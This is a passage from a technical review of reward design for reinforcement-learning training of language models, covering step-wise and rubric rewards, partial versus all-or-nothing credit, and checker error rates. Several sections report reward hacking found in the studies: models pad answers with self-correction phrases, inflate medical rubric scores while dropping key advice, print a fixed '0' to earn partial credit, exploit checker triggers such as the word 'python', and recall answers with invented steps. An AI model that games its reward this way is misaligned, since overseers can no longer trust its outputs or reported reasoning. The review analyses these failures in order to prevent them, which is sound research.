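Xie and colleagues report that average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 67.3% with an answer-based reward, 69.0% with a rubric score for the whole response and 72.5% with step-wise scores. They also report a "Faithful Reasoning Rate", the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps. On AIME 2025 it was 34.5% (10 of 29 solutions) with whole-response scores and 46.7% (14 of 30) with step-wise scores, a difference that could be due to chance. They emphasise that every right answer from the step-wise model had entirely correct steps, but so did all four right answers from the untrained model. The name "Faithful Reasoning Rate" is also misleading, because correct steps need not be the ones that produced the answer.

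### Fidelity to medical evidence

In medicine, a right answer may rest on an irrelevant study or a claim that the cited source doesn't support. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to search for medical evidence and rewarded them for using it properly. Their criteria follow the five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision.

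The researchers began with 26 criteria designed with clinicians and tested them on 300 sample solutions. They merged criteria that overlapped, removed those that solutions nearly always or never met, and had a model rewrite those that rarely applied. A medical expert reviewed the remaining 15. During training, a judge applies only the criteria relevant to each step. For example, it assesses a search on how well the search gathers evidence. The program then compares the step with others taken in similar situations.

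In one case, a 12-year-old with leprosy had four numb patches of skin. The trained model found that the more extensive form of the disease starts at six patches, and chose the two-drug treatment for the milder form. The untrained model noted the age and the number of patches but chose the three-drug adult treatment.

The table gives average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks. All three rewards include the final answer.

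| Model | Answer only | Plus a process score for the whole solution | Plus a process score for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 41.0% | 41.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 56.5% | 56.8% | 61.2% |

Nearly all the benefit came from assigning the scores to individual steps. This is stronger support for step-level rewards than the small AIME comparison.

The evidence on fidelity is weaker. The larger model's score for applying evidence rose from 23.3 to 41.4 out of 100, but the model had trained on those criteria, and 41.4 is still low. The model's scores were close to DeepSeek-R1's on most of the five stages, although DeepSeek-R1 answered 74.8% of the benchmark questions correctly. The criteria evidently capture only part of good medical reasoning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to satisfy them and still make unsupported claims.

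### The case for rewarding answers alone

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that a binary reward already favours sound reasoning, because sound reasoning is right more often. Let x be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that such a response has the right answer, and β the same chance for a response with flawed reasoning. The mean reward is m = xα + (1 − x)β. In a large group with standard deviation s, the average advantages are

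$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-x)(\alpha-\beta)}{s}, \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-x(\alpha-\beta)}{s}$$

Sound reasoning therefore becomes more common as long as α is greater than β, an assumption Wen and colleagues call logical coherence. In the four-option example, x = 0.4, α = 1 and β = 0.25, so sound responses get an average advantage of +0.90 and flawed ones −0.60. A flawed response that guesses correctly still gets +0.90, but wrong guesses are common enough to make the average for flawed responses negative.

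The assumption is plausible, since a complete and accurate derivation nearly always gives the right answer. But β, the probability that flawed reasoning gives the right answer, can be almost as high. If a model remembers the answer, its responses are right whether or not the reasoning is sound. Every advantage is then zero, so the flawed reasoning persists. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated a published training run. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of the responses still had flawed reasoning.

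An average over all flawed responses can also hide a type of flaw that training reinforces. Suppose 40% of responses are sound and always right, 20% recall the answer and invent the steps, and 40% are confused. If the recalled answers are right 95% of the time and the confused ones 10%, the mean reward is 0.63. Flawed responses as a whole are right only 38% of the time, so the theorem holds. But the responses that recall the answer and invent the steps get an average advantage of +0.66, so training makes them more common. Wen and colleagues accept that training can reinforce flawed reasoning when a model's biases happen to give the right answer.

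They also tested a 32-billion-parameter model before and after binary training, using a smaller model to judge the reasoning. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model was more likely to produce a right answer with sound reasoning at every number of attempts up to 1,024. When only the answer counted, the untrained model caught up as the number of attempts grew. But training made little difference on easier problems and brought no improvement on a set with many physics questions.

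This is good evidence that binary training can improve reasoning. It doesn't conflict with the results on Miracle Steps, because Wen and colleagues compared binary training with no training, while Mang and colleagues compared it with rubric training.

Reasoning doesn't always improve during training. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies problems on which models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning throughout training. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that, when the reward depended only on the answer, the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted their answer rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140 on problems combining images and text.

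### What rewarding the reasoning adds

TruthRL (Wei et al.) also scored the reasoning in the model's responses. Before training, the reasoning score was 92% for right answers, 12.1% for wrong answers and 0% for abstentions, and 50.2% overall. Training with the ternary reward raised the overall score to 56.6%, although the reward did not depend on the reasoning. About two thirds of this gain came from the change in the mix of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which would have raised the overall score to 54.4% even if the score for each kind of response had stayed the same.

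They then tried three ways of adding the reasoning score, r, to the reward. The table gives the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, followed by the overall reasoning score.

| Reward | Right minus wrong | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward alone | 37.2 | 56.6 |
| Ternary reward × (1 + r) | 37.0 | 54.7 |
| Ternary reward + a multiple of r | 36.1 | 59.1 |
| r for a right answer, ternary reward otherwise | 35.6 | 55.1 |

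Only the additive version improved the reasoning score, and it slightly worsened the balance of right and wrong answers. The multiplicative version is flawed because it gives a wrong answer −1 if its reasoning scores 0 but −2 if its reasoning scores 1. The last version sensibly treats a right answer with worthless reasoning the same as "I don't know", but it improved neither measure.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, had a judge check every claim in the model's reasoning. This made answers more faithful to documents supplied with the question, but less accurate on open questions without documents. They suggest that the judge mistook tentative ideas, which the model later corrected, for false claims. Checking all the reasoning also took a lot of resources, so they checked only a short summary of it. With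 Qwen3-4B, this raised the share of accurate claims on one set of long answers from 52.2% to 75.7%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers on TriviaQA from 18.8% to 28.9%.

Results were better when the reward targeted contradictions between reasoning and answer. For problems with images, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRubric*, built rubrics from the steps that a model's own successful solutions had in common. Ordinary accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 53.8% under an answer-only reward. When an answer counted only if the reasoning led to it, accuracy was 53.2%, compared with 47.1%. The judge made each training step take about 40% longer.

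### How a process reward can be gamed

A process reward reinforces whatever the judge accepts as good reasoning, and visible effort is easy to imitate. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, phrases of self-correction rose from 0.9 per response before training to 25.4 after training with a whole-response rubric. They argue that the model was inflating its score by repeatedly revising its work. They also report that 48.1% of its responses went in circles after training, but this was down from 56.8% before, so the rubric did not create that habit. The increase in self-correction is stronger evidence for their argument, though the rubric may not be the only cause, since there was no comparison with a model trained only on answers.

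Step-wise scoring reduced the phrases to 14.8 per response, still far above the original level. The program adds the rubric score to the advantage, so a response gains by satisfying more items. Xie and colleagues therefore overstate the benefit of keeping the rubric score separate from the answer reward when they say it removes the incentive to game the rubric. Step-wise rewards can fail in other ways. When the researchers removed the normalisation across responses, the model began writing each solution as a single step, and average accuracy fell to 56.8%.

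Rubrics can also encourage shortcuts. If most of a model's successful solutions share an unjustified assumption, Jia and colleagues' method could turn that assumption into a criterion. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that, as the language model improves, a fixed reward model may undervalue valid kinds of reasoning it has not seen. Checklists that add up points for a whole answer have similar problems.

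### Are better-looking steps more faithful?

When training removes a Miracle Step, the model may have learned to derive the result, or it may still recall the result and fill the gap with a convincing argument. A judge that reads only the text would accept either. The improvements in accuracy suggest that some of the new reasoning is useful, since merely filling gaps with convincing arguments would not help a model solve more problems.

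Accuracy can improve without the reasoning having more effect on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether the reasoning steps affect the answer (causal importance) and whether they are enough to verify it (verifiability). Under answer-only rewards, gains in accuracy did not correlate significantly with gains in causal importance (0.17), but did correlate with gains in verifiability (0.57). On tasks where both measures ended up low, models trained to answer without reasoning improved about as much as those trained to reason. On the other tasks, models trained to reason were 18 percentage points more accurate.

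Sound steps have some value even if they are unfaithful, because a nurse can check that 72 × 5 ÷ 3 is 120 whether or not that calculation produced the model's answer. To test whether the model used the calculation, one could change the weight in a half-finished solution to 50 kg and let the model continue. If it relies on its written steps, it should arrive at about 83 mg per dose. If it still answers 120 mg, the calculation did not produce its answer.

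## Partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards for long answers

A biography or a summary of treatment options contains many claims, so the reward needs a rule for combining their scores. If nine of an answer's ten claims are true, partial credit based on the share of true claims gives it 0.9. An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 only if every claim is true, so this answer gets 0. Experiments have often failed to show a benefit from partial credit, even though it separates this answer from one with ten false claims, while an all-or-nothing reward gives both 0.

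All-or-nothing rewards favour short answers. If each claim is 95% likely to be true, independently of the rest, five claims are all true 77% of the time and twenty only 36% of the time. Each further claim multiplies the expected reward by its chance of being true, so adding one never helps. Partial credit based on the share of true claims instead rewards padding. If nine of an answer's ten claims are true, adding ten trivial truths raises its score from 0.9 to 0.95. Under an all-or-nothing reward, padding can't make up for the false claim.

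### Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, applied an all-or-nothing reward to ordinary chat requests. For each request, they saved up to ten relevant web pages. During training, a search picks the eight passages closest to the model's response, and a 32-billion-parameter verifier compares them with the whole response. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Omissions don't lower the reward, and neither do claims that the passages don't mention.

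"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much reward as a correct answer. A model optimised only for this reward would therefore never give an uncertain answer. To limit this, the training objective includes a second term that penalises the model for drifting from its starting point.

VeriScore, the graded reward used for comparison, splits a response into claims and scores it by the share that retrieved documents support. The table shows the percentage of false claims in long answers, the percentage of wrong answers to short questions, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model assesses general helpfulness.

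| Model and reward | False claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 |
| VeriScore | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 |

The all-or-nothing reward cut the rate of false claims by 39.3% for the larger model and 43.0% for the smaller one. The VeriScore reward reduced false claims nearly as much in the larger model's long answers, but it made the model less helpful. The model's answers shifted towards vague generalities and true statements that were not asked for.

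After training, the larger model abstained on 55% of PopQA questions. Wrong answers fell from 71% of questions to 27%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When Chen and colleagues told the model to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not reduced its factual knowledge.

VeriScore gives partial credit, but it also requires support for each claim, whereas the all-or-nothing reward only requires that no claim be contradicted. Three further tests help separate the effects of these differences. Turning VeriScore into a binary reward with a cut-off of 0.5 still reduced helpfulness. Rewarding the share of uncontradicted claims made answers less relevant, and using a 0 to 10 rating from the same verifier led the model to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. The good results therefore came from requiring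 the whole response to be free of contradictions, not just from using a binary reward.

However, some of the stability came from the rules for stopping runs. Chen and colleagues stopped a run if any measure of general ability fell by more than 10%, and they stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000.

### What the drift penalty preserves

The 2026 conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* adds a theoretical result: the method makes responses with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the general form. Let a(y) be the probability of response y under the starting model and r(y) its reward. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved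 from a(y). The best possible distribution is

$$p(y) = \frac{a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by e^(1/β), and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. Since every error-free response gets the same factor, their relative probabilities stay the same.

Suppose the starting model gives a detailed true answer 20% of the time, a brief true answer 10% and a false one 70%. If e^(1/β) is 14, the new weights are 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7, which give probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%. The detailed answer is still twice as common as the brief one. As β approaches zero, the false answer disappears and the other two approach 67% and 33%.

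This result requires only that all error-free answers earn the same reward, so the reward need not be binary. A perfectly measured share of true claims would also meet this condition, because every error-free answer would score 1. VeriScore does not meet it, because a true claim loses credit when the search finds no support for it. The theory therefore supports rewarding all error-free answers equally, but it gives little reason to avoid partial credit for flawed ones.

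Even if training works perfectly, an all-or-nothing reward can make the typical answer shorter, because it removes answers with errors and longer answers are more likely to have one. If the starting model writes five-claim and twenty-claim answers equally often, and each claim is 95% likely to be true, 68% of its error-free answers will be the five-claim ones.

Real models also can't remove only the flawed answers. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies in an example with three valid answers and two invalid ones. The first gives a valid answer 93% of the time and keeps the variety of the starting model's valid answers. The second gives a valid answer 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The example's probabilities imply that the objective favours the second policy when β is below about 0.064. With a weak drift penalty, the objective can therefore favour a narrow set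 of safe answers over a varied set with slightly more errors.

Chen and colleagues saw a similar failure in one test with β = 0.001, where the model earned its reward with brief, uninformative responses. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The ideal distribution would be almost the same at both values, so the failure probably occurred because writing less is easier to learn than working out which claims are false.

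### Fewer false claims, and fewer true ones

After training with the all-or-nothing reward, Qwen3-8B's biographies contained an average of 13.6 claims, down from 30.0, while the number of true claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. This result is close to ideal, but most of the original claims on this task were false, so the model could drop many claims without losing many true ones.

Wang and colleagues also gave their main reward only when every claim was true, but they trained without a drift penalty. Their tests include tasks on which the original answers were mostly accurate. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were true gives the following counts per answer:

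| Test and model | True claims, before → after | False claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FactScore, Qwen3-4B | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| FactScore, MiMo-7B | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| LongFact, Qwen3-4B | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| LongFact, MiMo-7B | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| FACTS Grounding, Qwen3-4B | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| FACTS Grounding, MiMo-7B | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |

On FactScore, where most claims had been false, the models lost little or nothing of value. On LongFact, Qwen lost six true claims in exchange for avoiding about two false ones. On FACTS Grounding, which asks questions about a supplied document, MiMo lost seven to avoid fewer than two. If all true claims are equally useful, these trades make sense only when a false claim does at least three or four times as much harm as a true one does good. (Some of the lost claims may have been padding, in which case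 the trade is better than it looks.)

These losses occurred even though the reward deducted up to 0.2 from answers with little detail. That deduction is too small to encourage much detail. If a bare answer is certain to be true, adding detail raises the expected reward only when the added claims are more than 80% likely to all be true. If each claim is 95% likely to be true, the answer can include at most four more.

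Wang and colleagues tried two other countermeasures. One rewarded the model when a judge rated its answer more informative than the original model's. This didn't increase the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge rated shorter answers higher. The other rewarded the ratio of the new answer's claim count to the original's. It made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests. They also replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims, which improved claim accuracy only marginally. The large difference Chen and colleagues found between the two kinds of reward may therefore depend on their drift penalty and their way of checking claims.

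A designer could instead add 1 for each true claim and subtract λ for each false one. The usual confidence threshold would then apply to each claim, however long the answer already is. But every trivial truth would earn a point, so the scheme would again reward padding. To prevent that, someone has to write a rubric that lists the points an answer should make.

### How models game additive rubrics

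Most rubric rewards are weighted sums. If criterion i has weight wᵢ and the model meets it with probability pᵢ, the expected reward is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Each criterion therefore adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard it is to meet. With equal weights, recognising an emergency is rewarded no more than reminding the user to drink water. The model can already write the reminder, so training reinforces it sooner than the harder judgement.

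*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics and measured the effect on its medical advice in two ways. Coverage is the model's score on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. After training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

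The researchers detected the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how each edit changed the reward. The table gives the changes, in points out of 100, for the additive reward, for a version that groups the same criteria and requires all those in a group to be met, and for ProRubric, the researchers' own remedy.

| Edit | Additive | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
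|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the additive reward, a model could delete its most important advice, mention one more item and gain about six points. The paraphrase shows that changes of around one point mean little, so deleting the key advice brought practically no penalty. Even ProRubric penalises that deletion only lightly.

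ProRubric uses a language model to sort each checklist into two to five dimensions. For an urgent case, these might be ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. An answer receives a dimension's weight only if it meets all the criteria in that dimension and no failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", applies. Meeting one more criterion therefore adds more to the expected reward when the model being trained usually meets the others. Suppose a dimension has four equally weighted criteria and the model meets each of the first three half the time, independently. Meeting the fourth then adds 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the dimension's weight to the expected reward. If the model meets each of the first three 90% of the time, meeting the fourth adds 73%. Under an additive reward, it would add 25% in both cases.

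The researchers then trained models with several versions of the reward:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Additive, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Grouped criteria, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
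| ProRubric with partial credit in each dimension | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Shortening the answers did not by itself restore the lost appropriateness, so length was not the main cause. ProRubric recovered a little over a third of the loss, and partial credit within each dimension worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring. The improvement came from judging related criteria together, and asking the judge for one overall score worked just as well. ProRubric still adds up the dimension scores, and its answers still averaged 9,800 characters.

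In medicine, training the same model to imitate responses that had scored well on rubrics worked better than any of these rewards. Appropriateness reached 66.3 and coverage was about equal to ProRubric's, though accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points. Rubrics may therefore be safer as a way to select examples than as a target for reinforcement learning.

A language model did the scoring, and it agreed with doctors slightly less often than the doctors agreed with each other. Two judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers to the additively trained model's, but they disagreed about whether ProRubric was better than no training. The damage varies by subject. In creative and practical writing, additive training raised appropriateness by 16 points.

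A simpler protection is to give rubric credit only when the final answer is right. *LongTraceRL* (2026) tests this on questions about long documents, where the rubric checks for relevant entities. Average performance was 59.0 with this condition and 57.1 when wrong answers could also earn rubric credit. Without the condition, the model tended to list entities from the document instead of answering the question.

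### Rewarding the share of tests passed

Programming allows a cleaner comparison of partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards because partial credit can be based on test results instead of a judge's opinion. A full-pass reward is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise, while a pass-rate reward is the share of tests passed. The usual argument for the pass-rate reward is that it still provides a training signal when none of the sampled programs is fully correct.

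Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared partial-credit and all-or-nothing rewards with all other settings fixed. The table gives the percentage of test problems that a model solved in one attempt and in at least one of sixteen attempts.

| Model and algorithm | One attempt: full-pass / pass-rate | Sixteen attempts: full-pass / pass-rate |
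|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 / 40.9 | 57.6 / 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 / 40.8 | 58.8 / 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 / 44.2 | 59.1 / 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 / 22.8 | 30.5 / 28.8 |

In the first of these runs, the pass-rate reward sped up early learning, but the advantage faded. By the end, single-attempt results differed little in three of the four comparisons, and results over sixteen attempts were about two points worse with the pass-rate reward in all four. Giving harder tests more weight did not help either.

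Partial credit provided plenty of signal, but it was often misleading. One problem asks for the product of all the other numbers in a grid, modulo 12345. A brute-force program that multiplied everything together and then divided passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program took a better approach but passed fewer tests because of a bug. Partial credit reinforces the brute-force program, even though the other needs only a small fix.

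Li and colleagues took 392 problems for which no sampled program was fully correct and used DeepSeek-R1 to classify the programs as near misses or dead ends. In 36.5% of the 318 problems with both kinds, the best dead end passed more tests than the best near miss. In 57% of all 392 problems, at least one dead end had a positive advantage while a near miss had a negative one. The resulting updates largely cancelled out and hardly raised the probability of a fully correct solution.

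Partial credit can still be essential at the start of training. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles in an invented programming language. The model initially solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each, so a full-pass reward gave it nothing to learn from. A pass-rate reward brought some progress for about 100 steps, but the full-solution rate stayed below 0.01%. Sun and colleagues then started with the pass-rate reward and switched to the full-pass reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate climbed to nearly 100%.

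Li and colleagues tried the same sequence on their problems and found no clear benefit. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues' models could already solve many of the problems, so the full-pass reward had successes to reinforce. Partial credit seems most useful as a temporary aid on tasks where complete success is too rare to sample.

Even a small amount of crude partial credit can do harm. *Agnostics* (2025) trained a model to write Lua programs, with a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0.2 for one that ran without an error but gave wrong output. The model learned to collect the 0.2 by ignoring the problem and printing a fixed string such as "0", and it solved fewer problems than a comparison model. If a real attempt passes with probability p and crashes with probability c, it earns p + 0.2(1 − p − c) on average. Printing "0" earns at least 0.2, so it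 earns more than a real attempt whenever p is below c/4.

*RefineRL* (2026) reduces the reward for such early gains by squaring the share of tests passed before the first failure. Passing the first half of the tests then earns 0.25, and passing the second half adds another 0.75. Dead ends remain a problem, since a program that first fails after passing 84% of the tests would still earn 0.71.

For agents that modify existing software, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) combines partial credit with an all-or-nothing condition. The reward is the share of new requirements met if every test of existing behaviour still passes, and 0 otherwise. Meeting 3 of 12 requirements earns 0.25, but meeting all 12 while breaking one of 100 existing tests earns 0. This lets the agent learn from incomplete work without rewarding it for breaking existing features to add new ones.

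## Errors and costs of the checker used in training

The calculations so far mostly assumed a verifier that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. Suppose instead that it accepts a wrong answer with probability α and rejects a right one with probability β. If an answer has probability p of being right, the verifier accepts it with probability

$$p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)p$$

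An accepted answer earns 1, a rejected one −λ and an abstention 0. Answering therefore pays when this probability exceeds t = λ/(1+λ), the threshold for a perfect verifier. Solving for p gives

$$p > \frac{t-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

provided that α + β is below 1.

### How checking errors move the threshold

| Wrong answers accepted (α) | Right answers rejected (β) | Threshold at λ = 1 | Threshold at λ = 9 |
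|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 5% | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 10% | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 20% | 0.63 | above 1 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 0 | below 0 | 0.75 |

With a penalty of λ = 9 for wrong answers and a false rejection rate of β = 10%, an answer that is certain to be right only breaks even. If β is any higher, the model does best by declining every question. The general limit is β = 1/(1+λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 1% for a penalty of 99. The limit doesn't depend on α, the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, because α doesn't affect the expected reward for an answer that is certain to be right.

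False acceptances do more damage when the penalty is low. With α = 60% and λ = 1, even an answer that is sure to be wrong has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The risk can also be greater than the average α suggests, because the model chooses which wrong answers to write. If one style of plausible fabrication passes 70% of the time, it beats abstaining at λ = 1 but not at λ = 9. If it passes 95% of the time, it beats abstaining at λ = 9 as well.

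Checker errors also distort confidence rewards such as RLCR. A model gets the highest expected reward by stating the probability that the checker will accept its answer, rather than the probability that the answer is correct. If the checker rejects 10% of correct answers (β = 10%) and accepts no wrong ones (α = 0), a model that is certain of its answer should state 90% confidence.

A designer who knows both error rates can compensate by setting the penalty for a threshold of

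$$t' = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,t$$

With β = 10% and an intended threshold of 0.9, t′ is 0.81, so the penalty is 4.26 instead of 9. This adjustment works only if the verifier's error rates are about the same for every kind of question. If the verifier rejects 30% of right answers written as formulas and 5% of those written as plain numbers, a model trained with this penalty will learn to decline questions that need a formula.

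### What different checkers get wrong

Most of the measurements in this table come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors.

| Checker | Expense of one check | Typical fault | Measured example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match or similar rules | Almost nothing | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form | Rejected 7–14% of right answers in mathematics and 42–65% in general science |
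| Test suite | Running the program | Accepts wrong programs that the tests don't catch | Let an attacker pass a known-wrong patch on 28.5% of sampled software tasks |
| Proof checker | Running the proof, plus writing a formal statement | The formal statement differs from the intended problem | 84.5% precision when software also translated the answers into formal statements |
| Model judge | Running a second model | Accepts wrong answers | Accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500 |
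| Human annotator | Minutes of skilled time | Slips and inconsistent standards | About 20% of labels were wrong in a large set of graded solution steps |

The values in the first row limit how large the penalty λ can be with a rule-based checker. The largest usable λ is between about 6 and 13 in mathematics, but between 0.5 and 1.4 in general science, where even a penalty of 1 may be too high.

These error rates are averages over particular setups, and a better setup can lower them a lot. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, the λ = 10 model answered about two thirds of the hard MATH problems. The checker accepted 95.8% of those answers, so it wrongly rejected at most about 4% of them, although the model may have learned to decline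 problems whose answers the checker tended to reject.

Checkers of the same type can err in different directions. One mathematics reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. When language models wrote tests for software repair, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

A checker's errors can also concentrate on the hardest problems, where they matter most. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a model judge that had no reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. A model trained with such a judge and a penalty for wrong answers would learn to decline hard problems it could have answered correctly.

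### Training on noisy verdicts

A binary reward tolerates much more noise than an error penalty does. On average, a right answer earns 1 − α − β more than a wrong one, a difference usually called J. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the direction of learning depends only on the sign of J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that when errors are random, accuracy rises if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and falls if J is negative. In the paper's experiments on Python programming, the direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted.

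Training with an error penalty requires a more accurate checker than binary training does, because the model can choose between answering, where the reward depends on the noisy check, and abstaining, where it doesn't. Gupta and Joshi report a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. Its J of 0.896 is excellent for binary training, but at λ = 9 the best policy under this checker is to abstain on every question.

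Rad and colleagues also predict that random noise slows learning without changing where it ends. The evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, described by Gupta and Joshi, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards inverted on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. But *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added false acceptances and rejections to training on grade-school mathematics and found that the resulting accuracy gap persisted when the models sampled many more responses per question. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that noise leads to a strictly worse policy. Gupta and Joshi point out that a penalty for drifting from the starting model can explain part of the disagreement, because training then settles at a point that depends on J.

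Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a model can learn the pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built such errors into a checker for simple arithmetic tasks. Accuracy was 85.6% with a clean checker. It fell to 0.6% when the checker also accepted any response containing the word "python", and stalled at 64.3% when it also accepted any response that opened with "Certainly". The model didn't exploit a trigger that the checker rewarded only half the time. Neither the overall error rate nor J predicted these outcomes.

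Natural faults in a checker can be much less harmful. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about 105 per task). The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, yet the two trained models differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. About half of the suspect rewards went to programs that were wrong, but the share of such programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong outputs. The model seems to have kept its old mistakes without learning to find gaps in the tests. That is reassuring for small models and runs of 400 steps, but a stronger model, or one trained for longer, might find the gaps.

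If the error rates are known, the training program can also correct the update directly. A method by Cai and colleagues estimates the false-rejection rate by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the false rejections depended on format, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. The method failed when the wrong labels resembled the model's own mistakes, and nobody has tested it on errors that a model can exploit.

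### Grading faults in the abstention studies

The same faults affect the experiments on abstention. Terven and colleagues used exact matching both to train their models and to test them, then audited 150 responses. ChatGPT proposed a label for each response and one person reviewed all of them. The audit confirmed all 64 responses that exact matching had marked right and all 24 abstentions. Of the 62 responses marked wrong, the audit judged 40 right, 19 wrong and three unclear.

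The researchers chose the sample to cover different kinds of case, so these counts don't give β for the whole test. But some of their training prompts set a threshold of 90%, where a β above 10% would make constant abstention optimal. False rejections may therefore be one reason why reinforcement learning brought so little benefit. They can't be the only reason, because the answer selector also learned from exact-match labels and did better. With the audited labels, the selector's lead over the confidence filter on TriviaQA fell only from 0.0183 to 0.0180 points per question.

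Terven and colleagues also considered a model judge, but its verdicts matched the intended label in only 44 of 56 test cases (79%). They required 90%, so they didn't use it.

False rejections probably also explain why the model that Wei and colleagues trained with a rule-based check abstained on nearly everything. At their penalty of λ = 1, abstaining on every question is optimal only when the false-rejection rate β exceeds 50%, but a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would abstain on everything at a lower β.

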